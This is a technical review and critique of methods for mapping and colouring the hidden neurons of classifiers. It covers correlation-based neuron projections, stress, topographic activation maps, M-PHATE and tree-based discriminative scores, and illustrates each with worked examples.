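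The researchers also chose multidimensional scaling because, in preliminary experiments they do not report in detail, it gave more coherent relationships between neurons that discriminate a particular class. The layout uses no class labels, but the choice of layout method depended on them to some extent. This slightly weakens any later argument from same-coloured clusters in the neuron map, since the researchers had already preferred the method that showed such clusters better. They also say that other methods would work if they preserve distances well, so a reader could reasonably ask whether the clusters would still appear with a different method.

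### Opposite, silent and rarely active neurons

Taking the absolute value puts neurons 1 and 2 at the same point, although each is most active where the other is inactive. This is sensible for studying classification, because both neurons carry the same information and the next layer can convert one into the other with a negative weight and a bias. But only the activations show whether two adjacent points are neurons that respond together or in opposite ways.

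Exact opposites are rarer than the example suggests, because the hidden layers replace negative sums with zero. Two neurons with exactly opposite weights and biases compute the sums $z$ and $-z$, so whenever one is active, the other outputs zero. If the sums are normally distributed around zero, the correlation between their outputs is only −0.47, which gives a distance of 0.53. A neuron that fires only for 3s and one that fires only for 8s also don't land next to each other. If each class makes up a tenth of the images and the neurons are simply on or off, their correlation is −0.11 and their distance is 0.89. A neuron that fires for everything except 3s does land on the same spot as the one that fires only for 3s.

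If a neuron outputs zero for every image, its correlation with any other neuron is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. An analyst can leave such neurons out or assign their correlations a value. Setting the correlations to zero puts each of these neurons at distance 1 from every other neuron, including those that also output only zeros, and so scatters neurons that behave identically.

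Neurons that rarely fire cause a subtler problem. If two neurons fire only for the same image out of 2,000, their correlation is exactly 1, so they look like perfect duplicates based on a single image.

### Distances that cannot all be right

The distance between neurons 1 and 3 is 1, but the route through neuron 4 is only 0.293 + 0.293 = 0.586. So $1-|r|$ violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Distances on a page, or in a space of any number of dimensions, always obey this rule, so some of the error in the layout above would be unavoidable however many dimensions we used.

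The reason is geometric. If we subtract each neuron's mean from its activations and rescale the results so that their squares add up to one, each neuron becomes an arrow of length 1 in a space with one dimension per image. The correlation between two neurons is then the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Neurons 1 and 4 are 45° apart, as are neurons 4 and 3, while neurons 1 and 3 are 90° apart. Angles satisfy the triangle inequality, but one minus the cosine can violate it because it equals half the squared distance between the tips of the arrows. For example, three points in a row, one unit apart, have squared distances of 1, 1 and 4, and 4 is more than 1 + 1.

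*Pearson Distance is not a Distance* (2019) proves this failure for the signed version, $1-r$, and shows that its square root does obey the triangle inequality. The square root still puts opposite neurons as far apart as possible. For an analyst who wants opposites together, van Dongen and Enright (2012), in *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations*, give a suitable alternative:

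$$\sqrt{1 - r_{ij}^2}$$

This is the sine of the angle. The three distances in the example become 0.707, 0.707 and 1, which are the sides of a right-angled triangle, so three points on a page can match them exactly.

Switching to the sine would mainly change how tightly related neurons cluster on the map. Both formulas rank pairs of neurons in the same order, and multidimensional scaling works with either, but two neurons with a correlation of 0.9 are 0.1 apart under the original formula and 0.44 apart under the sine. The original formula therefore draws related neurons as tight clumps, which makes groups easier to spot but exaggerates how sharply they are separated from the rest. Drawing the map both ways would show how much of a clump's compactness comes from the formula.

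### Stress

Even a distance that obeys the triangle inequality may not fit on a page. Neurons that are all uncorrelated with one another are all at distance 1, and a plane has room for only three points at equal distances (the corners of an equilateral triangle). A fourth forces an error. Stress measures the total error in relation to the size of the distances. With $\hat d_{ij}$ for the distance on the page, one common version is

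$$\text{stress} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i<j} (d_{ij} - \hat d_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}}$$

A perfect layout has a stress of 0, and the layout of the four invented neurons has a stress of 0.19. The best layout for four uncorrelated neurons is a square with sides of 0.85 and diagonals of 1.21, which has a stress of 0.17. All six pairs are equally unrelated, but the square makes neurons that share a side look more closely related than neurons on opposite corners.

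The problem grows with the number of neurons. When hundreds of uncorrelated neurons are spread evenly over a disc of the best size, the stress is about 0.42. Some pairs are 1.8 apart and others nearly touch, although every distance should be 1. So closeness on the page is weak evidence that two particular neurons are related, and an analyst who cares about the pair should look up its correlation. A real map with a stress near 0.42 fits its distances about as badly as a map of completely uncorrelated neurons.

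The main text of the founding study does not report the stress of its neuron projections. A single stress value would not show whether every group of related neurons stays together. A layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs, and a group of ten related neurons accounts for only 45 of them, so the layout could scatter that group completely with hardly any effect on the total stress.

### The choice of images

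In the six-image example, neurons 1 and 3 are uncorrelated because brightness and thickness vary independently. Without the first and last images, the remaining four run from a dark background with thin strokes to a bright one with thick strokes. Both neurons output 0, 1, 1, 2 on these four images, so their correlation rises from 0 to 1 and they move from opposite ends of the map to the same spot, although nothing in the network has changed.

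Chance correlations of this kind shrink as the sample grows. For two unrelated neurons, the correlation in a random sample of $n$ images is typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.22 for 20 images and 0.02 for the 2,000 used in the founding study. A larger sample does not remove correlations that come from the dataset itself. If most bright photographs in a collection show boats, a neuron that responds to brightness will still correlate with one that responds to boats.

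The mix of classes has a similar effect. Two neurons that fire mostly for 3s will correlate over a sample of all ten digits, even if one responds to the slant of a 3 and the other to the thickness of its strokes. Over a sample of 3s alone, they might be uncorrelated. A neuron projection of the usual mixed sample therefore mainly reflects how neurons' responses vary between classes and shows little about how they vary within one.

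Finally, the formula detects only straight-line relations. A fifth neuron might output 1 for dark and bright backgrounds and 0 for medium ones. Neuron 1's output would determine this neuron's output exactly, but their correlation would be 0, so the map would place them as far apart as it can. Spearman's correlation, which replaces activations with their ranks, can handle curves that only rise or only fall, but not this one. Mutual information would detect the relation because it measures how much knowing one output reduces uncertainty about another, whatever the shape of the relation, though it is harder to estimate from a limited sample.

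### Topographic activation maps

While a neuron projection compares neurons image by image, Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, compare them class by class. They average a neuron's activation over the images of each class and subtract its average over all the classes, which gives one number per class for each neuron. They then place neurons with similar numbers near each other and draw one map per class, all with the same layout. Red marks neurons that are more active than usual for that class, blue marks less active ones, and white marks no difference. They also colour the space between neurons, so that each map looks like the maps of scalp activity that neuroscientists make from electroencephalography.

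This choice can greatly change the distance between two neurons. Suppose that, in the house-number digits, one neuron fires only for light 3s and another only for dark 3s, and that each kind makes up half of the 3s. Their averages per class are identical, so a topographic map puts them on the same spot. Over individual images they never fire together, so $1-|r|$ puts them 0.95 apart. Averaging is useful for finding which neurons serve which class, but it would have hidden the distinction between light and dark digits that Rauber and colleagues found.

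Averaging does have the practical advantage of needing few images. Krug (2024) tested this on the pixels of MNIST digits in her doctoral thesis, *Neuroscience-Inspired Analysis and Visualization of Deep Neural Networks*. When the digits were centred, the average of about 1% of the images of the digit 0, or some 60 images, looked the same as the average of the whole class. But when the digits appeared at random positions in a larger image, only the largest subset tested, 56%, came close.

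Krug and colleagues tried eleven layouts, which differ in what they count as alike. One links the 7.5% of neuron pairs with the highest cosine similarity and arranges the resulting graph. After the mean is subtracted, cosine similarity equals the correlation between class averages if the classes are weighted equally. The method keeps the sign, so it does not link neurons with opposite response patterns. Another layout uses principal component analysis, which is also sensitive to the size of the response and can separate two neurons that follow the same pattern at different strengths. The other basic layouts are t-SNE, UMAP, a self-organizing map (a grid trained so that adjacent cells resemble each other) and a particle swarm, in which similar neurons attract and dissimilar ones repel. The remaining five start from one of these six and use the swarm's forces only to space the neurons evenly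 over a disc.

Krug and colleagues then compared the layout methods mainly by how their maps looked. They first discarded methods whose layouts had gaps or were not round. They ran the rest 100 times each on MNIST networks and scored the coloured maps by how little they changed when blurred or shrunk, and by whether they had few, large patches of colour. UMAP followed by even spacing did best overall. On a perceptron with 128 hidden neurons, t-SNE with even spacing was about as good on the blurring and shrinking tests, but its maps were more fragmented. The swarm on its own, from a random start, was no better than placing neurons at random.

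In the thesis, Krug repeated the comparison with a new score that rewards large, compact patches. UMAP with even spacing again came first for the perceptron. For convolutional networks, principal component analysis with even spacing had the best average score, although UMAP produced the best single maps. Computing 100 layouts took 2 minutes with the swarm alone, 43 minutes with UMAP and almost 5 hours with t-SNE.

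None of these scores tests whether neighbours on the map respond alike. To colour a convolutional network's map, Krug had to reduce each filter's grid of activations to a single number. When she used the maximum, nearly everything turned red, and the scores were high for every method and often for the random layout too. She warns that visual quality does not imply useful information about the activations. The even spacing also distorts the map, because it moves neurons without regard to what they respond to and removes gaps that might have separated groups.

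Silent neurons are easier to handle with class averages. After the subtraction, a silent neuron still has a usable description, ten zeros, so silent neurons can collect in one place. In a network trained on small pictures of clothing, Krug and colleagues found an area that stayed white on the map of every class. They suggest that the network may be larger than it needs to be, or that some of its neurons never activate. However, a neuron that is equally active for every class would also appear white, so the colour alone doesn't show that a neuron is dead.

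They also used the maps to look for mislabelled data. After relabelling 90% of the T-shirts in the clothing test set as trousers, they drew separate maps for correctly and wrongly classified images. The map for misclassified "trousers" closely resembled the map for correctly classified T-shirts, which pointed to the planted error. Maps can also look alike when a network truly confuses two classes, as they saw with sneakers and ankle boots, so someone would still have to look at the images.

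### M-PHATE: following neurons through training

Krug and colleagues also drew topographic maps of a network during training. They computed the layout once, for the trained network, so only the colours change from map to map. *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2019) had earlier used a method called M-PHATE, in which the neurons change position during training. Each point is one hidden neuron at one epoch, so a network with 192 hidden neurons trained for 300 epochs gives 57,600 points.

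The method first runs a sample of $p$ images through the network at every epoch. It standardizes each neuron's activations by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, because a constant bias would otherwise dominate the comparison and the next layer can rescale any output anyway. For two neurons at the same epoch, the squared distance between their standardized activations works out as

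$$\|T_i - T_j\|^2 = 2p\,(1 - r_{ij})$$

M-PHATE thus also relies on correlation, but keeps its sign. Two neurons with opposite responses are as far apart as possible, whereas the founding study's formula puts them at the same point.

The next step links the points in a graph. A neuron at epoch $\tau$ has links to other neurons at the same epoch and to itself at other epochs, with strengths

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|T_{\tau,i}-T_{\tau,j}\|^{\alpha}}{\sigma_{\tau,i}^{\alpha}}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|T_{\tau,i}-T_{\upsilon,i}\|^{2}}{\epsilon^{2}}\right)$$

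Different neurons at different epochs are not linked. The width $\sigma_{\tau,i}$ adapts to how crowded the neuron's surroundings are, $\alpha$ controls how steeply the link strength falls off, and $\epsilon$ is the same for all neurons. The method then uses a random walk that is more likely to follow stronger links. Two points count as close if walks starting from them tend to end up in the same places after a certain number of steps. Multidimensional scaling turns these distances into the picture.

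Gigante and colleagues tested M-PHATE on a perceptron with three layers of 64 neurons that learned to classify MNIST digits. The points moved far in the early epochs and less and less later. Neurons that responded most to the same digit gradually came together. Neurons from different layers were often placed side by side, which a projection of a single layer cannot show.

To check the layout, they took the ten neurons most similar to each neuron at the same epoch and counted how many were still among its ten nearest on the page. M-PHATE kept 26% of them, and t-SNE, applied to all the points without the graph, kept 6%. Random positions would keep about 5%, since each neuron has 191 others around it. M-PHATE therefore still lost about three quarters of the close neighbours, but it preserved each neuron's own path much better, keeping 95% of its nearest epochs. M-PHATE has to fit 300 epochs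 into one picture, so a map of a single layer at a single moment may well keep more neighbours. That would need the same count to confirm it, which is easy to run on any neuron projection.

The method's most interesting use is in studying forgetting. Gigante and colleagues trained networks on five tasks in succession, each a choice between two digits, and grouped the neurons by their positions before and after every change of task. Across nine combinations of training method and type of problem, the networks whose groups changed most tended to have the highest final loss. The researchers describe this as a strong negative relation between stability and loss, but much of it comes from the type of problem. The three hardest combinations, in which the network had to tell all ten digits apart without knowing the current task, had both the least stable groups and the highest losses. Among the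 three easiest combinations, the network with the lowest loss had the least stable groups.

The M-PHATE pictures showed a similar pattern for memorization. Rauber and colleagues had suggested using neuron projections to study dropout, a training technique that switches off neurons at random and supposedly keeps them from depending on each other. In the M-PHATE pictures, the network with dropout had by far the most widely spread neurons, while networks trained on random labels or random pixels, which can only memorize, had hardly any spread. Across all the networks, the rank correlation between spread and the gap between training and test loss was −0.98, or −0.95 when the pictures used only training images. An analyst could therefore look for signs of memorization without setting any data aside. But there were only about eight networks, and the random labels and pixels are extreme cases that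 make a strong correlation easier to obtain.

M-PHATE assumes that a neuron gives one output per input, but in a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and feeds its own state back in, a neuron gives one output per step. Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues (2024), in *Multiway Multislice PHATE*, extended the method by making each point a neuron at one step and one epoch. Each point is linked to other neurons at the same step and epoch, and to the same neuron at every other combination of step and epoch. They tested the method on simulated systems with known behaviour and on networks trained on recordings of neural activity and human movement. The number of points is the product of neurons, steps and epochs, so even a modest network of 100 neurons trained on 50-step sequences for 100 epochs produces half a million.

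## Colouring each neuron by the class it discriminates best

A discriminative neuron map uses colour to add class labels to a neuron projection, based on a score for each pair of neuron and class. Rauber and colleagues took this score from feature selection, where analysts rank features by how much they help a classifier. They first applied it to one class, colouring each neuron of an MNIST network by how well it separates 8s from other digits. Their SVHN map covers all ten digits.

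### From decision trees to scores

The scores come from decision trees, which sort images through a series of tests. Each test compares one neuron's activation with a threshold, sending images below the threshold down one branch and the rest down the other. To score neurons for the digit 3, the algorithm labels every image "3" or "not 3" and builds trees that separate the two groups.

A good test leaves mostly one label in each branch. Entropy measures how mixed a group of images is. If a fraction $p$ of the group are 3s, the entropy is

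$$c = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 0 bits if all the labels agree and 1 bit for an even mixture. Rauber gives entropy as a typical choice of measure in his thesis. For a test that divides a group $D_u$ into $D_v$ and $D_w$, he defines the impurity decrease as

$$\Delta_u = |D_u|\,c(D_u) - |D_v|\,c(D_v) - |D_w|\,c(D_w)$$

where $|D|$ is the number of images in a group. Take 1,000 images, of which 100 are 3s. Their entropy is 0.469 bits per image, or 469 in total. Suppose a neuron exceeds some threshold for 90 of the 3s and 10 other images. The two branches then have 47 and 79 bits left, so the test has an impurity decrease of 343. A perfect test lower in the tree, on a leftover group of ten 3s and ten other digits, contributes only 20. Tests near the top therefore count for much more, because they act on more images.

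A neuron's raw score in one tree is the sum of the decreases from all the tests that use it. Dividing by the sum for all neurons turns it into a share, and the final score is the average share over $T$ trees:

$$s_{c,j} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\sum_{u \in U_{t,j}} \Delta_u}{\sum_k \sum_{u \in U_{t,k}} \Delta_u}$$

$s_{c,j}$ is the score of neuron $j$ for class $c$, and $U_{t,j}$ is the set of tests in tree $t$ that use neuron $j$. For each class, the scores of all neurons in the layer add up to 1.

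Averaging the trees helps only if they differ. Rauber and colleagues use extremely randomised trees, which are all trained on the same images but use tests chosen partly at random. At each branching point, the algorithm draws a random subset of neurons. For each neuron, it picks a random threshold between the lowest and highest activation among the images that reach that point, and it keeps the best of these tests.

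Each neuron then takes the hue of the class for which it has the highest score, and that score sets the saturation. Neither the paper nor the thesis gives the number of trees used for the neuron maps, though Rauber used 1,000 in his feature-selection experiments. In a layer of 512 neurons, the average score for a class is 1/512, or about 0.002, so using the scores directly as saturation would leave almost every point grey. Rauber and colleagues describe visible coloured groups, so they probably rescaled the scores for display, but they do not mention doing so.

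### Four neurons and three digits

Suppose a layer has four neurons and the sample contains 1,000 images, 100 of each digit. An analyst builds one tree for each of the digits 3, 5 and 8 and stops each tree early. Each tree has a starting entropy of 469. The table gives each neuron's total impurity decrease, with its share in brackets.

| Neuron | 3s | 5s | 8s | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 (0.50) | 20 (0.10) | 4 (0.10) | Red (3), saturation 0.50 |
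| 2 | 84 (0.42) | 80 (0.40) | 6 (0.15) | Red (3), saturation 0.42 |
| 3 | 8 (0.04) | 70 (0.35) | 6 (0.15) | Blue (5), saturation 0.35 |
| 4 | 8 (0.04) | 30 (0.15) | 24 (0.60) | Green (8), saturation 0.60 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 40 | |

Neuron 4 has the strongest colour on the map, but its tests remove only 24 of the 469 bits for the 8s, about 5%. Neuron 1 looks paler even though it removes 21% for the 3s. The layer as a whole hardly separates the 8s, so neuron 4 accounts for 60% of a very small total. Rauber and colleagues warn that, because they normalise the score over the neurons for each class, a highly saturated neuron may discriminate weakly in absolute terms.

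The normalisation can also change the hue, which the paper does not mention. Neuron 4 removes more entropy for the 5s (30) than for the 8s (24), yet it is coloured green because other neurons remove most of the entropy for the 5s. The hue therefore shows the class for which a neuron has the largest share of the layer's discrimination, which need not be the class that the neuron separates best.

The hues also depend on the missing detail about rescaling. Dividing every score by the same number would not change any hue. If the analyst instead divides the scores for each class by the highest score in that class, neuron 2 gets 0.84 for the 3s and 1.00 for the 5s, and turns from red to blue. This method also gives every class a fully saturated neuron, however badly the layer separates that class.

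Leaving out the division by the total often changes nothing, because many implementations keep adding tests until every final group contains only one label. The entropy left after one test is the starting entropy for the tests below it, so the decreases in such a tree add up to the full 469 bits. This is true even if the neurons output random noise, because a tree with enough tests can separate any images whose activations differ. Trees that stop early can have different totals, as in the example, but those totals are still measured on the images used to build the trees.

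For the same reason, an analyst cannot compare brightness between maps. Rauber and colleagues show the scores for the digit 8 before and after training. The scores in each map add up to 1, so a darker point in the second map may mean only that the neuron has a larger share of the total, not that it has become better at detecting 8s.

### Runners-up and silent neurons

In the table, neuron 2 is almost as useful for 5s (0.40) as for 3s (0.42), but the map shows it as plain red. A reader looking for neurons that separate 5s would overlook it, although it removes more entropy for that digit than neuron 3, the only blue one.

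A more extreme case is a neuron that is on for the digits 0 to 4 and off for 5 to 9. It provides one bit of information about which digit an image shows, while a neuron that is on only for 3s provides 0.469 bits. But the uncertainty about whether an image shows one particular digit is 0.469 bits, and testing the first neuron removes only 0.108 bits of it, whichever digit is chosen. Testing the second neuron removes all of it for the 3s. The first neuron would therefore usually look paler. Its score would also be nearly the same for all ten digits, including the five for which it is off, so chance could decide its hue. Under the colouring rule, neurons that single out one class score higher than neurons that divide the classes into large groups.

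Such overlaps need not be common. On the Corel photographs, Rauber used the same kind of score to choose 12 features for dinosaur drawings and 14 for buses, and no feature was in both sets. Together, the 26 features separated these two classes from the other eight as well as all 150 features did, with test accuracies between 98.48% and 98.79% for three classifiers. Always answering "neither" would get about 80%. But these features were designed by hand, and the neurons in a trained layer may have more overlap between classes.

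A neuron can get a class's colour by staying inactive for that class. For example, a neuron that fires for every digit except 3 perfectly separates 3s from the other digits, and the impurity decrease is the same whichever branch the 3s take. The neuron therefore gets the hue for 3. This is reasonable for showing what information the layer contains, but someone who clicks on the point and looks at the images that activate it most strongly will see every digit except 3. To avoid confusion, each point could have a plus or minus sign showing whether the class raises or lowers the activation.

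### Copies and extreme activations

Suppose that a layer has five identical copies of neuron 1. A test that needs this information can use any of them, so over many trees each copy gets about a fifth of the credit, roughly 0.10 for the 3s instead of 0.50. The five neurons are therefore paler, even though the layer now represents 3s more redundantly.

Rauber regards the averaging over trees as an advantage because it helps to prevent one feature from receiving the whole score when others are closely related to it. This is an advantage for ranking, but on a map it makes a neuron's saturation depend on how many similar neurons there are as well as on how useful it is. The layout partly remedies this, since perfectly correlated neurons belong at the same spot, and adding up the scores in a tight group gives roughly the score that a single neuron would have in its place. The sum is only approximate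 because five copies have more chances than one to be in the random subset.

Copying a neuron can also change the hue of other neurons. Suppose one neuron separates 3s as well as another separates 5s, and a third helps a little with both. If the layer has many copies of the detector for 3s, they leave fewer useful tests for the third neuron in the trees for 3s. The third neuron may then turn blue, the colour for 5s, even though its own activations have not changed.

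A single extreme activation can also lower a neuron's score. Suppose a neuron outputs between 0 and 1 for 1,999 images and 10 for one image. The algorithm picks thresholds uniformly at random from the whole range, so about nine out of ten fall between 1 and 10, where the test separates only that one image from the rest and will seldom be the best in the subset. Rauber notes that stretching a feature's values doesn't affect decision trees as long as their order stays the same. This is true of trees that try every possible threshold, but not of trees that pick thresholds at random from the range. Replacing each neuron's activations with their ranks before building the trees would remove the problem, at least for neurons without many ties.

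### Neurons that are informative only together

A pair of neurons can carry information that neither carries alone. Suppose two neurons are each either on or off. For 3s, exactly one is on, and it is equally often either neuron. For other digits, both are on or both are off, equally often. The state of one neuron then doesn't change the odds that an image is a 3, but the two states together determine whether it is.

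In a tree that uses just these two neurons, the first test provides no information and the two tests below it remove all the entropy. If the order of the neurons is random, each gets full credit in half the trees and none in the other half, so both score 0.5. The forest can therefore detect joint information that no neuron-by-neuron measure would find.

*Understanding variable importances in forests of randomized trees* (Louppe, Wehenkel and colleagues, 2013) gives this a theoretical basis. It analyses totally randomised trees, in which each test uses a randomly chosen variable, and assumes unlimited data and unlimited trees. Under those conditions, a variable's importance is zero exactly when it is irrelevant, and adding or removing irrelevant variables does not change the importance of the relevant ones. The importances also add up to the information that all the variables jointly provide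 about the class.

A neuron map meets hardly any of these conditions. It uses 2,000 images, and its trees choose the best of several random tests. Louppe and colleagues discuss how the properties may change for such trees. In a review published with the paper, a NeurIPS reviewer also points out that the theory covers discrete variables and tests with one branch per value, whereas activations are continuous and the trees in the thesis have two branches per test.

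Choosing the best test makes joint information harder to find. At the top of a tree, neither neuron in the pair is useful on its own, so any neuron with even a weak connection to the digit will beat both. One of the pair is chosen only when its competitors are equally useless or when it looks useful by chance. The algorithm must then draw its partner. If each test considers 22 of 512 neurons (about the square root, a common setting), the chance of drawing the partner is only 4.3% at each branching point below. By the time the partner is drawn, there may be few images left to separate.

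Madelon, the artificial dataset Rauber tried out his map of features on, is a practical test of this, because its creators made the 20 informative features useful only in groups. Its two classes are equally common. Rauber scored the features with 1,000 extremely randomised trees, using only the 1,332 training cases. The table gives the accuracy on the test cases with all the features, with the best 20, and with the best 20 minus the lowest-scoring one, which lay apart on the map.

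| Features used | Nearest neighbours | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 54.94% | 66.17% | 55.84% |
| Best 20 | 88.62% | 88.92% | 86.68% |
| Best 20 minus one | 88.92% | 88.92% | 89.22% |

With all 500 features, two of the classifiers did little better than guessing, but with the best 20, all three were right in well over 80% of cases. The test cases weren't used to select the features, so the improvement is real. This is good evidence that tree scores can identify features that work in groups, even among hundreds of useless ones.

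But Rauber did not compare the selected features with the 20 that the creators had made informative, so some of the selected features may have been irrelevant. The support vector machine classified 17 more test cases correctly without the twentieth feature, which suggests that it may have been irrelevant. The cut-off of 20 is also the true number of informative features, and an analyst looking at a layer of neurons has no such number to aim for.

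The same procedure was less successful on the photographs of skin lesions. With the best 20 features, the nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy on the 251 test images rose from 73.71% to 77.69%, while the support vector machine's fell from 77.69% to 74.9%. The differences are ten and seven images, so neither is strong evidence, but low-scoring features may still contain information that some classifiers can use.

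Even when the scores are right, the map can't show which neurons discriminate a class only in combination. Both members of the pair above would have the hue for 3, so a reader would naturally take each for a detector of 3s. To find such neurons, the analyst could score each neuron alone and look for those whose forest score is much higher than expected from their individual score.

### Other ways to score a neuron

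In the 2015 feature-selection tool by Rauber and colleagues, some scores rated features one at a time, others rated them together, and a third group was based on the results of trained classifiers. Rauber and colleagues considered the third group, which includes the tree scores, the most reliable in general. They cautioned that no score guarantees the best subset of features, because finding that subset takes far too much computation.

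Three measures that look at one neuron at a time are useful for comparison. A common class selectivity index finds the class with the highest average activation, $\mu_{\max}$, and compares it with the mean of the averages for the other classes, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$:

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

For a neuron that never outputs negative numbers, the index runs from 0 (equal averages) to 1 (the neuron is active for only one class). The second measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a random image of a 3 activates the neuron more than a random image of another digit, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the neuron's activation does not rank 3s above or below other digits overall, and both 0 and 1 mean perfect separation. The third measure is the mutual information between the activation and the label.

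The following table applies them to six invented neurons. Each digit makes up a tenth of the sample, so the mutual information between an activation and the label "3 or not" is at most 0.469 bits.

| Neuron's behaviour | Selectivity index | Area under ROC curve for 3s | Mutual information for 3s |
|---|---|---|---|
| On for every 3, off otherwise | 1 | 1 | 0.469 |
| Off for every 3, on otherwise | 0.06 | 0 | 0.469 |
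| On for half of the 3s, off otherwise | 1 | 0.75 | 0.186 |
| On for one 3 out of 200, off otherwise | 1 | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| Outputs 1 for 3s, and 0 or 2 equally often for each other digit | 0 | 0.50 | 0.469 |
| One of the pair that works only jointly | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The selectivity index does worst. It gives the maximum score to a neuron that responds to a single image, because it ignores how many images of the class activate the neuron. It also barely detects the neuron that is inactive for 3s and active for other digits. The area under the ROC curve handles both neurons well and shows the direction of the response, but it misses the fifth neuron, whose activation for 3s lies between two values for other digits. A decision tree can isolate that middle value with two tests.

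Mutual information covers every case except the last, but it is again hard to estimate. Activations are continuous, so an analyst must first sort them into bins. If the bins are very narrow, nearly every image falls in its own bin, and even a useless neuron seems to determine the class.

None of these three measures depends on the other neurons. Five copies of a perfect detector all get the top score, and a weak neuron scores low even if the rest of the layer is worse. The three are therefore better suited than the forest score to describing a particular neuron. However, they cannot find neurons that matter in combination, as the last row shows, so the forest score is better for that purpose.

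A fourth option is to train a linear probe, which is a linear classifier on the layer's activations, and to read a neuron's importance from its weight. The weight's sign shows whether the neuron's activity or its silence indicates the class. However, the weight's size depends on the scale of the neuron's outputs, so if they double, half the weight has the same effect. Standardising the activations first corrects for this. Duplicate neurons are also a problem, because the probe can divide the weight among them in any proportion without changing its predictions. Depending on how training penalises weights, one copy may get all of it.

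Rauber describes two methods that start from linear classifiers. Recursive feature elimination trains a classifier, removes the feature with the smallest weight and repeats, and a feature's score is the round in which it is removed. He considers this unsuitable for scoring features individually, because a relevant feature can be removed early if a similar one remains. Randomised logistic regression instead trains many classifiers on random subsets of the data, with a random penalty for each feature. Among similar features, different ones then get the weight in different classifiers. A feature's score is how often its weight is not negligible, so the scores for a class do not have to add up to 1.

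The choice between such methods changes how the map is coloured. On the skin-lesion data, Rauber coloured the same map of features first by tree scores and then by randomised logistic regression. The two distributions of relevance were very different, and the second method gave high scores to fewer features. The methods agreed much better about which features were useless, many of which hardly varied between photographs. When he kept 58 mostly relevant features, the number of test images that each of three classifiers got right changed by at most four out of 251. An analyst can probably trust a very low score more than the exact order of the highest ones. However, the comparison covers only one dataset, and the features were not neurons.

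Linear weights already connect each neuron in the last hidden layer to the ten outputs. These weights show how the network uses a neuron's activation, whereas every score above measures how useful the activation could be to someone reading it. A neuron may be highly informative about 3s but have almost no weight in the output layer. A quick check would be to compare the neuron's hue with the class to which it has the largest weight. Switching the neuron off (ablation) is a more direct check.

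### Figures to publish with a map

A map needs at least one number per class to show how well the layer separates that class. To get this number, the analyst can build the trees on half of the images and test them on the other half. The founding study's maps use test images that are new to the network, but the trees that produce the scores were built using those images' labels. Plain accuracy is a poor measure for one digit against nine, because always answering "not a 3" is right 90% of the time. The average of the accuracy on 3s and the accuracy on the rest is better, since that answer scores only 50%. In the invented layer, this average would show readers that the green of neuron 4 means very little. The analyst could also use it to fade the hue of a badly separated class.

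The map should show each neuron's runner-up class, perhaps as a coloured ring around the point, and the gap between the top two scores. For neuron 2 the gap is 0.02, so readers should treat its best class as undecided.

The hue can also depend on the random numbers used to build the trees. If a neuron's share for one class varies from tree to tree with a standard deviation of 0.02, the average over 100 trees has a standard error of 0.002, as large as the average score in a layer of 512 neurons. With 1,000 trees, the standard error falls to about 0.0006. Repeating the scoring with different random seeds and reporting how often each neuron keeps its hue would show which colours are stable despite the randomness of the trees. Drawing different samples of images would show how far the colours depend on the sample. Retraining the network would show whether a similar division of hues reappears,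 although neuron 460 in one network does not correspond to any particular neuron in another.

It would also help to shuffle the class labels among the images and recompute the scores. The labels then have no real connection with the activations, but the scores for each class still add up to 1. The highest scores in several shuffled runs show how much colour the procedure produces by chance. A neuron whose original score is no higher than these should be grey.

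Finally, viewers can tell only a limited number of classes apart by hue, a problem Rauber and colleagues acknowledge for datasets with many classes. Ten hues spread evenly around the colour wheel are 36 degrees apart, while a hundred are 3.6 degrees apart. The problem is worse in a discriminative neuron map than in an ordinary coloured scatterplot, because the map also uses saturation, and pale colours are harder to distinguish than strong ones. Separate maps for each class, like the first picture for the digit 8, avoid this problem and also show runners-up, but the reader has to compare many pictures to find out what one neuron does.

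## Whether neurons divide into class specialists

Rauber and colleagues introduced neuron projections using the 512-neuron last hidden layer of the convolutional network for MNIST. Ignoring colour, they saw only some ill-defined clusters in the trained layer. When they coloured each neuron by how well it separates 8s from other digits, the high-scoring neurons all lay near each other, whereas high-scoring neurons were scattered before training. The other digits showed the same change. Rauber and colleagues concluded that training creates sets of closely related neurons that "work together in the classification task".

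Their discriminative neuron map for SVHN, which covers the same layer of the convolutional network, contains compact clusters. They conclude that the neurons fall almost completely into groups with related roles. They suggest using such maps to find a class for which a layer has no specialists, which could help explain why a network classifies that class badly.

The main text shows neuron maps only for these two accurate networks, not for the much less accurate CIFAR-10 network. Readers therefore cannot see whether similar groups form in a network that makes many mistakes.

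### Later evidence

Minch's doctoral thesis, *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023), repeated the experiments with the same datasets, network designs, training settings and distance formula. He describes the work as largely inspired by the original. His pictures, also from before and after training, show the neurons that separate 0s instead of the 8s shown in the original. He adds a discriminative neuron map for MNIST, which he finds the most intuitive. His conclusion about SVHN repeats the original sentence almost word for word.

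Each round of training starts from random weights, so the second round suggests that the groups do not depend on one particular set of starting weights. It does not test whether they would appear with another architecture or another measure of similarity. Minch also judged the groups by eye and reports no numerical quality measures for the neuron maps, although he uses such measures for projections elsewhere in the thesis. In the M-PHATE pictures by Gigante and colleagues, neurons that respond most to the same digit came together during training. This evidence is more independent because it comes from a different network and layout method.

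Hao, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *A Biologically Plausible Supervised Learning Method for Spiking Neural Networks*, mapped neurons by their connections instead. Their network, whose neurons communicate through brief pulses as nerve cells do, had 6,400 excitatory neurons in its hidden layer and ten output neurons, one per digit. They used t-SNE to position each hidden neuron according to its ten outgoing weights, and coloured it by the digit it most likely represented, judging by its activity during training. Neurons of the same colour clustered together.

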